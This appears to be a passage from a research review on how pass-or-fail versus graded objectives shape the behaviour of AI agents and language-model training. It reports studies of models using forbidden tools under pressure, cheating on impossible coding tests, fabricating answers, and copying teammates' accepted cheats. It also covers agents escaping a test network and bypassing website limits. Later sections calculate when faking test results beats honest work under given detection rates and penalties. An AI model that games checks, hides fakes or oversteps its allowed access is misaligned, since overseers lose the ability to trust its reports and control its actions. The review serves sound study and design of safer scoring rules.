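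After 12 turns, or sooner if the agent gave up, it received a message that raised the pressure. Each of the 12 messages was more severe than the last and often came from a more senior person. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure, such as an approaching deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace the agent. The benchmark has 5,874 tasks, one for each combination of its 979 scenarios and six kinds of pressure.

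Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% by the end of the messages. But the first figure comes from a single round of at most 12 turns, and the second from up to 13 rounds and 156 turns. An agent with a small, constant chance of using the forbidden tool in each round would also use it in more scenarios if given more rounds.

The last column of the table shows how much of the rise this could explain. It assumes that the agent's chance in every round stays at the no-pressure rate. If p is that rate, the share after 13 rounds is

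1 − (1 − p)¹³

This is an upper limit for an agent with a constant chance in each scenario, because the total is lower if some scenarios are more tempting than others.

| Model | No pressure | After all messages | Limit from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
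| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeds its limit, so its chance of using the forbidden tool must have risen during the run. GPT-4o's chance probably rose too, because it would reach its limit only if it were equally likely to use the tool in every scenario, and its rates ranged from 28% in biology to 58% in cybersecurity. For the other models, repeated opportunities alone could explain the increase.

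The timing of the violations suggests that the messages had some effect, since GPT-4o committed more than 90% of its violations immediately after a new message. But each message also started a new round. GPT-4o gave up in about half of its rounds, and each time the simulation moved on to the next message until none were left. A control group that received neutral reminders equally often would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being prompted again.

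Other results are hard to reconcile with an agent that calculates its chance of finishing. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate by similar amounts. A deadline leaves less time to succeed, but a promise of greater influence, another of the six, doesn't make the safe tool less likely to work. The forbidden tool's name also affected the rate, although a name doesn't change the probability of success. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the tool a harmless-sounding name, without changing its function or the warnings about it, the average rate rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

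Ambiguous instructions probably don't explain why the models used the tool. When asked whether the agent was allowed to use it, they answered "no" more than 99% of the time. They most often justified using it anyway by saying that the task required it. That justification fits a win-only objective, but a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its action.

### Steering a model towards desperation

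Researchers can also look for causes inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each with a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave a *vector*, or direction in the model's activity, for each emotion.

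To check the vectors, the researchers used messages that imply an emotion without naming it. The message for "desperate" came from a user who had been out of work for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. Researchers can also add a vector to the model's activity while it works, which is called *steering*, and see whether its behaviour changes. This tests whether the vector causes the behaviour, whereas measuring the vector's activity shows only a correlation.

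The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes tests of the model on programming tasks with requirements it couldn't honestly meet. One task set an unrealistic time limit for the code to run. The "desperate" vector became steadily more active as the model's attempts failed, until the model found a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Under stronger "desperate" steering, the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning looked methodical and composed.

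Steering doesn't change the tests or the rules for passing them, so adding the vector shouldn't change the choice of an exact maximiser with a fixed estimate of its chances. But the vector may also carry information about how badly the task is going. Steering could then make the model act as though its shortfall were larger, much as the hint may have done in the chess study. Steering a model towards desperation on a task it is completing easily would help to separate this effect from any effect of desperation itself.

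Imitation is another possibility. To predict human writing, a model has to learn that a desperate character "will make different choices than a calm one", as Sofroniew and colleagues put it. When a task goes wrong, the model may behave the way characters do after failure in the stories it has read, without calculating its chance of success. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the vectors don't imply that the model feels anything, and their evidence comes from a single model.

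### Finishing early and doing the minimum

An agent has less reason to cheat on a nearly finished task, but such a task can still expose a weak definition of success. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a data-entry setting in which a model has to answer a short set of tasks and save the answers to a file. One task has no description, and the model knows that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in roughly the right format.

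Some models made up an answer instead of leaving a gap or reporting the problem, as an honest agent would. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an article that didn't exist, after seeing that the check would accept it. This amounted to falsely claiming to have finished a task that was, in most respects, nearly complete.

Adding one instruction to skip any task the model couldn't solve brought the fabrication rate below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Most of the fabrication therefore depended on the model having no clear alternative. A model with a firm preference for passing the check would have kept inventing answers, because a skipped task fails the check.

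An agent that does the minimum is harder to identify when its work is honest. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that models relied on their first attempts in research tasks. A win-only agent would do this if its first draft met the standard for acceptance. So would an agent that wanted the best possible result but overestimated its draft, or one whose training had rewarded quick answers.

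The theory doesn't predict that a win-only agent will stop early. Suppose an agent believes its work has a 95% chance of counting as a success, and that another hour of checking would raise this to 97%. If success is worth 1, the extra hour of checking is worth 0.02. The agent stops if an hour of effort lowers its payoff by 0.03 and continues if it lowers it by 0.01. If effort doesn't lower its payoff at all, it keeps checking for as long as it has any doubt. Once it is certain of success, stopping and continuing are worth the same to it, so its objective doesn't determine which it does.

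The same objective can lead an agent to stop too soon or to work too long. To interpret an agent's behavior, an observer needs to know how confident it was and what it stood to lose by continuing.

### Going further than the task allows

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent had taken actions nobody asked for during its cybersecurity tests. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it could only pass or fail. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

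The model left the simulated network in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. We can infer little about the cause from the rate alone. An agent might leave because it is stuck, because it misunderstands where the network ends, or because it has found a promising route and has no reason to check whether that route is allowed. Comparing the model's progress just before it left with its progress at the same point in the other 34 runs would be more informative.

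Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers a wider range of work. It describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw,
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website,
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee,
- getting around the limits of the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages.

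Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, but it cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the detailed examples came from ordinary jobs such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. Anthropic classes most of the cases as *persistence*, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. These agents were behind in this report's sense, because normal work would have left the task unfinished.

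The word "most" describes only the incidents, and a list of incidents can't show how often an agent stops when it should. If Claude met a restriction in 10,000 tasks, stopped properly in 9,990 and worked around it in ten, all ten incidents would show persistence.

Unclear instructions probably contributed. According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. An agent whose instructions don't include such limits may treat a blocked page as another technical problem to solve. It would be misunderstanding the rules, which could happen as easily with a graded objective as with a pass-or-fail one.

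### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reran tasks from ImpossibleBench on newer models in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Every agent had instructions not to tailor its code to the tests and to abort and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified. Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

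In other experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Honest code always failed one test, so both groups faced the same shortfall, and a greater need to cheat can't explain the difference.

The record may have shown agents that cheating was allowed, how to cheat, or both. To separate these possibilities, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted by the system. The share fell to 68% when an added line described an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Imitation explains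 this result better than a calculation about success, because an agent aiming only to have its work accepted would have little reason to copy something the reviewer had just rejected.

Other results are consistent with shortfall having some effect on cheating. Among agents that saw six teammates submit honest code that failed, and saw no cheating, 14% cheated, compared with none of the agents that saw an empty record. They may have inferred from the failures that honest work wouldn't pass. This is the closest Vaid's experiments come to putting an agent visibly further behind, and it had a much smaller effect than seeing one cheat accepted.

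Agents also cheated much more when one sentence told them that the system would label a submission as accepted if the code passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated in the comparison group, whose agents belonged to a team with an empty record and did not read the sentence. Team membership could have contributed to the difference, but agents working alone without the sentence had cheated at a similarly low rate in the earlier experiment.

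The sentence stated the completion criterion, so an agent that had been unsure what counted as success may have pursued that target more directly. Vaid prefers the explanation that agents read acceptance as permission, and the agents often cited it that way in their written reasoning. Both explanations predict more cheating, so the comparison can't show which is right.

Models also differed widely. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Its honest code fell as far short as the other models', so being behind is not enough to make an agent cheat, though it may affect agents that are already inclined to.

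### An experiment on the scoring rule

Vaid changed what agents knew about the rule for acceptance, and Zhong and colleagues changed how strongly the instructions emphasised the tests. Both kept the tests pass-or-fail. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used several kinds of scoring, but used each for a different task. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would need to give the same agent the same task under both a pass mark and a graded score.

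These experiments would also need to offer the agent a gamble that doesn't break any rules. Suppose an agent must repair a program that has ten tests and has time for only one of two permitted approaches. A cautious repair is certain to pass five tests. A complete rewrite has a 20% chance of passing all ten and an 80% chance of passing only two, for an average of 3.6. The instructions give the agent these odds.

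| Scoring rule | Cautious repair | Rewrite | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with 4 or more tests | 100% | 20% | Cautious repair |
| Succeeds with 8 or more tests | 0% | 20% | Rewrite |
| One point for each test | 5 points | 3.6 points | Cautious repair |

An agent that follows the scoring rule should switch to the rewrite only when the pass mark is eight, while an agent acting from habit would make the same choice under all three rules. Adding urgent language to half of the runs would test whether tone matters even when the agent is safely ahead. Showing some agents a teammate's choice would measure imitation. Every version should specify exactly what the agent may not do and what score it receives for stopping, so that unclear rules can't explain the differences.

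The same set-up can test for slack play. After the cautious repair, the agent could have an easy way to fix a sixth test. Doing so adds nothing to its score under a pass mark of four but adds a point under the graded rule. If agents fix the test equally often under both rules, their care doesn't depend on the objective in their instructions.

Such an experiment is affordable. It needs about 200 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of agents that gamble. The runs should cover many different programs, because repeating one task 200 times reveals little about other tasks.

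A scoring rule in the instructions doesn't necessarily set the model's objective, because training may have taught it to seek a pass whatever the instructions say. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more cheating after reinforcement learning in all four pairs of models they compared. To test the effect of the objective itself, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, giving some copies pass-or-fail rewards and others graded ones, and then run the experiment on every copy.

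## Pass-or-fail and graded rewards in training language models

Several research groups have trained copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards. They mostly measured how well the copies solved problems or judged their own answers, and didn't test whether a copy that was behind would take a permitted gamble. Their results still show what a model can and can't learn from a pass-or-fail reward.

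Much of this work uses *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the result, for instance by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running a set of tests. The attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. This *binary reward* is a win-only utility because a careful solution and a lucky guess both earn 1.

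### Problems that teach nothing

A popular algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times, often 8 or 16. It then compares each attempt's reward R with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, each attempt's reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

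A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which makes the effect easy to calculate. If the model solves a problem with probability p, successes have an average advantage of 1 − p and failures have an average advantage of −p. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives a total upward push of p(1 − p) from successes and an equal downward push from failures. This amount is the variance of the reward, which is largest when the model solves the problem half the time and zero when it always or never does.

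Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a similar result for ordinary GRPO. Its update points away from the failed attempts and towards the successful ones, and is multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They also give the probability that all G attempts in a group get the same reward:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of solving the problem | Variance of the reward | Groups of 8 that teach nothing |
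|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 66% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.010 | 92% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal.

When every attempt in a training group gets the same reward, the signal is flat and the reward doesn't change the model's habits. This differs from a Go engine, where noise determines the choice when the signal is flat. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the remaining updates came mainly from a penalty for drifting from the original model.

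On problems the model always solves, a pass-or-fail reward does not discourage sloppy work. If eight programs all pass the tests, a clumsy one gets the same advantage as a clean one.

A model can still improve on a problem that gives it no direct training signal, because learning carries over from other problems. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on software repairs improved its success rate on repairs it had not trained on from 44% to 77%, a slightly larger gain than on the training problems.

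A missing signal also doesn't explain every failure to learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 901 problems through five training runs. Problems that earlier work had classed as unlearnable produced unanimous groups 68% of the time, versus 53% for learnable problems and 21% for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 "unlearnable" problems gave the model at least as many useful updates as the average learnable problem, and the model still improved slowly on them.

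### Filtering and reweighting problems

The simplest remedy is to discard unanimous groups and draw new problems until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this *dynamic sampling*. Adding it to a system that already had several other improvements raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. The researchers added the changes one after another, and a different order might have changed the gain.

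Filtering wastes work, because the model has to generate the attempts before the algorithm can discard them. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), getting at least one success and one failure on a problem takes an average of

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

attempts. This is 3 attempts when the model solves the problem half the time, 10 when it solves it 10% of the time and 100 when it solves it 1% of the time. The method in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) saves some of this work by predicting each problem's difficulty before the model attempts it. *ReNCE* (2026) filters more strictly. It uses a problem only when at least half the attempts fail, and permanently removes any problem that the model solves more than 80% of the time.

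Discarding a problem doesn't help the model learn to solve it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for concentrating training on problems of middling difficulty, and gives hard problems more attempts. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds correct solutions from a teacher model when every attempt has failed. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) points out that, on problems the model usually fails, dynamic sampling also strengthens the penalty for wrong answers more than the reward for right ones, so the model mostly learns to avoid mistakes it has already made.

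Other methods keep the problems but change how much each one counts. Decugis and colleagues compare many of these weightings. For four of them, the table shows how strongly a problem influences the model's training, relative to a problem the model solves half the time. The figures assume many attempts at each problem.

| Weighting | Solved 10% of the time | Solved 50% | Solved 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
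| Dr. GRPO: p(1 − p) | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| GRPO: √(p(1 − p)) | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Power weighting: p(1 − p)² | 0.65 | 1 | 0.07 |
| MaxRL: 1 − p | 1.80 | 1 | 0.20 |

On software repair problems, Decugis and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO improved success more on the easier problems than on the hardest ones. Power weighting and MaxRL spread the improvement more evenly. Their own method, FADE, gives the most weight to problems whose success rate is close to the model's current average, so a model that solves 20% of its problems learns most from those it solves about 20% of the time. On a programming benchmark, FADE beat the best fixed weightings whether the model had one attempt or many. FADE also adjusts the balance between rewarding successes and penalising failures, so the weighting by difficulty may not account for the whole gain.

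### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A binary reward also encourages a form of desperate play, in which a model guesses even when it is probably wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a question for which a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, which is better than abstaining. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this rule, whatever the model believes about the answer.

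This is a choice about risk, and a more accurate calculation wouldn't change it. It is easier than the hockey coach's choice because the scoring rule doesn't penalize a wrong guess, though the guess may harm the person who receives it. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

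Kalai and colleagues also checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests therefore encourage guessing. The proof concerns the best strategy under a scoring rule, but it doesn't measure how much of real models' guessing comes from such rules. They argue that the errors begin earlier, when a model first learns to imitate text, and that scoring rules help them persist.

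Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers. If t is the required confidence, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's list of examples puts this penalty at 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at any confidence above 67%.)

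| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 70% | −0.2 | "I don't know" |
| 80% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 90% | 0.6 | Answer |

Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions. Otherwise, whether a cautious or a bold model does best could depend on a hidden penalty.

In group-relative training, a penalty for wrong answers would also let the model learn from some groups in which no attempt is correct. Suppose six of eight attempts give a wrong answer and two say "I don't know". The binary reward gives all eight a 0, so the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty of 3, the wrong answers fall below the group mean and the two abstentions rise above it, so the model learns to abstain more often. If one of the six guesses had been right, the binary reward would have reinforced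 that guess and discouraged the two abstentions as much as the five wrong answers. The binary reward therefore encourages guessing through questions on which guesses sometimes succeed, and the habit may spread to questions on which they almost never do.

A designer can get the same result by rewarding abstention. Scores of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer lead to the same choices as the penalty of 3, because they are that scheme's scores with 3 added to each and the result divided by 4. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models with moderate rewards for abstaining greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

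### Adding a reward for calibration

A model could instead answer every question and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of the accuracy of a forecast. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out at

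p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model reports its true chance of being right, so the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It can't gain by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it, because the reward for that is exactly 0.

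Damani and colleagues show that the guarantee depends on using a scoring rule with a bounded penalty. With a logarithmic score, an honest answer that has a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average, which is less than a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model could not always be sure of the answer. The table compares the new reward with a binary one. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

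| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After the model was trained with the binary reward, its calibration error equalled the share of questions it got wrong, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would have the same calibration error. The binary reward did not depend on stated confidence, so training did not reward accurate confidence estimates.

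The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with nearly the same accuracy. Simply instructing the model trained on the binary reward to analyse its uncertainty before answering helped much less, lowering its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Even with the new reward, the model remained too confident on unfamiliar questions and sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

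The Brier score can also restore a training signal to groups in which every answer is wrong. If the attempts state different confidences, they earn different rewards, and the model learns to be less confident on such questions.

### Credit for passing some of the tests

Programming tasks offer an obvious graded reward, the fraction of tests a program passes. This reward can distinguish between failed attempts, so the model should be able to learn from a hard problem even when every attempt fails. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared it with an all-or-nothing reward, keeping the model, problems and other training settings the same.

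They trained three models with GRPO and one of them again with RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each run had 768 updates, and each update used 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. The table gives the share of 403 new problems that the models solved completely, first in a single attempt and then at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: fraction of tests | 16 attempts: all-or-nothing | 16 attempts: fraction of tests |
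|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit made the first model learn faster early in training with GRPO, but the all-or-nothing version caught up. With 16 attempts, partial credit did slightly worse in all four comparisons. The differences are small for a test of this size, but nothing in them suggests that partial credit produces a better final model. In the first comparison, the two versions also agreed on 97% of the training problems, so partial credit didn't make a new set of problems solvable. Starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing after 256 updates made little difference.

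To find the reason, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which none of the 16 attempts had passed every test. The model learns nothing from these attempts under all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit did produce updates, but on average they barely changed the model's probability of writing a known correct solution.

The fraction of tests passed was a poor guide to how close a program was to being correct. In one problem, the program had to multiply all the numbers in a grid except one and give the remainder after division by 12,345. A brute-force attempt that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84% of the tests but was too slow for the rest. Another used a better method but failed every test because of a small error. Partial credit reinforced the first attempt and discouraged the second, even though the second was closer to a full solution.

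Li and colleagues had another language model sort the failed attempts into those that needed a small repair and those that took a wrong approach. In 57.4% of the problems, partial credit reinforced at least one wrong approach while discouraging at least one repairable attempt. The figure depends on that model's judgment, but it is consistent with the weak updates. A program that earns partial credit with a wrong approach resembles a Go engine that gains territory without improving its chance of winning.

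### Collecting credit without solving the task

Partial credit can do more damage when a program earns it without attempting the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model learned to write programs in Lua. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. The model often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed something like "0".

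Two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6% of 105 held-out problems, while a model trained on all-or-nothing reward solved 24.8%. On a second benchmark they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. The second result is weaker evidence, because two other models trained on all-or-nothing reward with the same settings scored only 19.9% and 21.6%.

With partial credit, a dummy program that just prints "0" can earn more on average than a serious attempt. Suppose a pass earns 1, a crash earns 0, and a program that runs but gives a wrong answer earns 0.2. A serious attempt with a 10% chance of passing, a 50% chance of crashing and a 40% chance of giving a wrong answer earns 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average, while the dummy always earns 0.2. All-or-nothing reward would favour the serious attempt, by 0.1 to 0. Partial credit makes the model too cautious, because a serious attempt risks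 losing the certain 0.2. When no program in a group passes, the model can learn only from which ones crash. The scheme in *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives at least 0.6 to any program that runs and prints something, at least three times what the dummy earns here.

Graded rewards can also give every response in a group the same score. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained on a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a second language model uses to grade each response. During training, the responses increasingly included statements that they satisfied the rubric, even when they left out the required derivation or explanation, and the grader could give high scores for these statements. After 600 training steps, 41.2% of the groups of eight responses had full marks for every response. Some responses may have deserved them, but the rubric score could no longer separate good responses from bad ones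 in those groups. To find the undeserved marks, the researchers regraded suspicious responses and required the grader to quote the text that met each criterion.

*CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) claims a larger effect, that the choice of reward decided which of two policies was better at Coup, a card game in which players bluff about the roles they hold. One policy imitates recorded moves, and the other was trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. With a graded reward for gaining coins, keeping cards and matching the recorded move, the imitator earned an average of 1.04 per game and the Q-learner −0.29. When the reward was instead 1 point for each move that matched the eventual winner's, the Q-learner scored 6.74 and the imitator 3.38.

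The experiment doesn't establish this, because the Q-learner's training also increased from 100 to 1,000 episodes. The first reward directly favoured the imitator because it was given for copied moves, and the second was given for resembling a winner rather than for winning. Huynh also scored the policies on these rewards, not on games won. A fairer test would train the Q-learner for the same number of episodes on each reward, then count its wins against the same opponents.

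## Choosing completion criteria for AI agents

A developer who deploys a trained agent usually can't change the rewards it learned from, but does choose its *completion criterion*, the rule that decides whether a task counts as done. Take a coding agent that has to repair a program before a deadline. The program has 20 tests, the agent's current fix passes 17 of them, and there is time for one more step. The agent can:

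- **submit the partial fix**, which is certain to pass 17 tests,
- **rewrite the program**, which overwrites the partial fix and has a 10% chance of passing all 20 tests and a 90% chance of passing only 5,
- **report that it is blocked** and explain what went wrong.

The table gives each option's average score under three possible rules. The calculations assume that the agent maximises its score, which language models do only roughly, if at all.

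| Option | Pass or fail | Fraction of tests passed | Pass plus 0.4 × fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the partial fix | 0 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Rewrite | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.23 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent rewrites the program under pass-or-fail, although this lowers the average number of tests passed from 17 to 6.5. It submits the partial fix under the other two rules. Any chance of passing all 20 tests justifies the rewrite under pass-or-fail, while the mixed rule requires a chance above 18% and the fraction rule requires one above 80%.

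The right rule depends on what the tests cover. If they cover 20 separate features, a program with 17 working features is most of what the developer wanted, and the rewrite will probably destroy it. If they cover 20 ways to break into the same system, closing 17 of them may be worth very little, and a 10% chance of closing all 20 could be better.

Sometimes the developer can avoid the problem by letting the agent save the partial fix and fall back on it. The rewrite then can't lower the result, so the agent should try it under all three rules.

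### What an honest report is worth

None of the three rules gives credit for a report. Suppose a full repair would save the developer ten hours of work, and a clear report of the problem would save two. If a full repair is worth 1, the report is worth 0.2. If the developer adds this credit to the pass-or-fail rule, the report scores higher than the rewrite, 0.2 to 0.1.

The credit also determines how confident the agent must be before it takes a risk, just as a reward for "I don't know" determines how confident a model must be before it answers a question. At 0.2, the agent tries the rewrite only if the chance of success is above 20%. At 0.6, it would give up on a repair with an even chance of success. If working also reduces the agent's reward, the agent has another reason to give up early, so the developer should give the credit only for a report that lists the failing tests and what the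 agent tried. The agent could also submit the partial fix, labeled as incomplete.

One experiment supports giving agents a way to stop. GPT-5 cheated far less on contradictory repair tasks when it could ask for human help. The experiment didn't vary the credit for a report, so it doesn't help a developer choose between 0.2 and 0.5.

### When the agent can fake the result

Suppose the agent can also fake the result, for example by editing the tests so they always pass. It has a 70% chance of going undetected and earning full marks. If it is caught, it earns nothing.

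| Rule | Best honest option | Faking |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Rewrite, 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Pass or fail, with a report worth 0.2 | Report, 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Pass plus 0.4 × fraction | Partial fix, 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Fraction of tests passed | Partial fix, 0.85 | 0.70 |

The mixed rule stops the agent from gambling on the rewrite but not from faking, because a successful fake earns both parts of the score. The weight on the fraction would have to rise from 0.4 to above about 4.7 for the partial fix to beat the fake. Even the fraction rule deters faking only because the agent is nearly finished. If its partial fix passed only 13 tests, the agent would earn 0.65 for honest work and 0.70 for faking.

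The developer can also penalise fakes. If the chance of detection is d, the penalty is D and a report is worth r, faking earns (1 − d) − dD on average. Under pass-or-fail, the agent therefore prefers the report when

D > (1 − d − r) / d

With a detection rate of 30% and a report worth 0.2, the penalty has to be above about 1.7 for the report to be better than the fake. If a report gets no credit, the penalty has to be above 2 for the rewrite to be better than the fake. With the report worth 0.2 again, raising the detection rate to 50% lowers the necessary penalty from about 1.7 to 0.6, and at 80% the report is as good as the fake with no penalty.

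A penalty can fail if the agent can hide its fakes. If more careful hiding cuts the detection rate from 30% to 10%, faking is worth 0.73 even with a penalty of 1.7. A penalty can also fail if the training system limits its size. If the system raises all rewards below −1 to −1, faking is worth 0.4 at the 30% detection rate, twice as much as the report. The agent then has limited liability, like an agent that can't lose more than its remaining budget.

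### Why an agent with a finite goal might never stop

Now suppose the agent's program passes all 20 tests with plenty of time left. The wasteful moves of Go engines suggest that the agent might become careless, but there is also an argument that it would never stop working.

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then check again. Each round of tests is less useful than the one before, but if testing has no downside for the agent and nothing else has a higher expected utility, it keeps testing and keeps acquiring resources for more tests.

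Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes the same argument about an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI still prefers a plan with a 99.99% chance of producing one pink car to a plan with a 99.9% chance, however much more energy the first plan uses. Capping utility doesn't limit effort, because the AI can always make success a little more likely.

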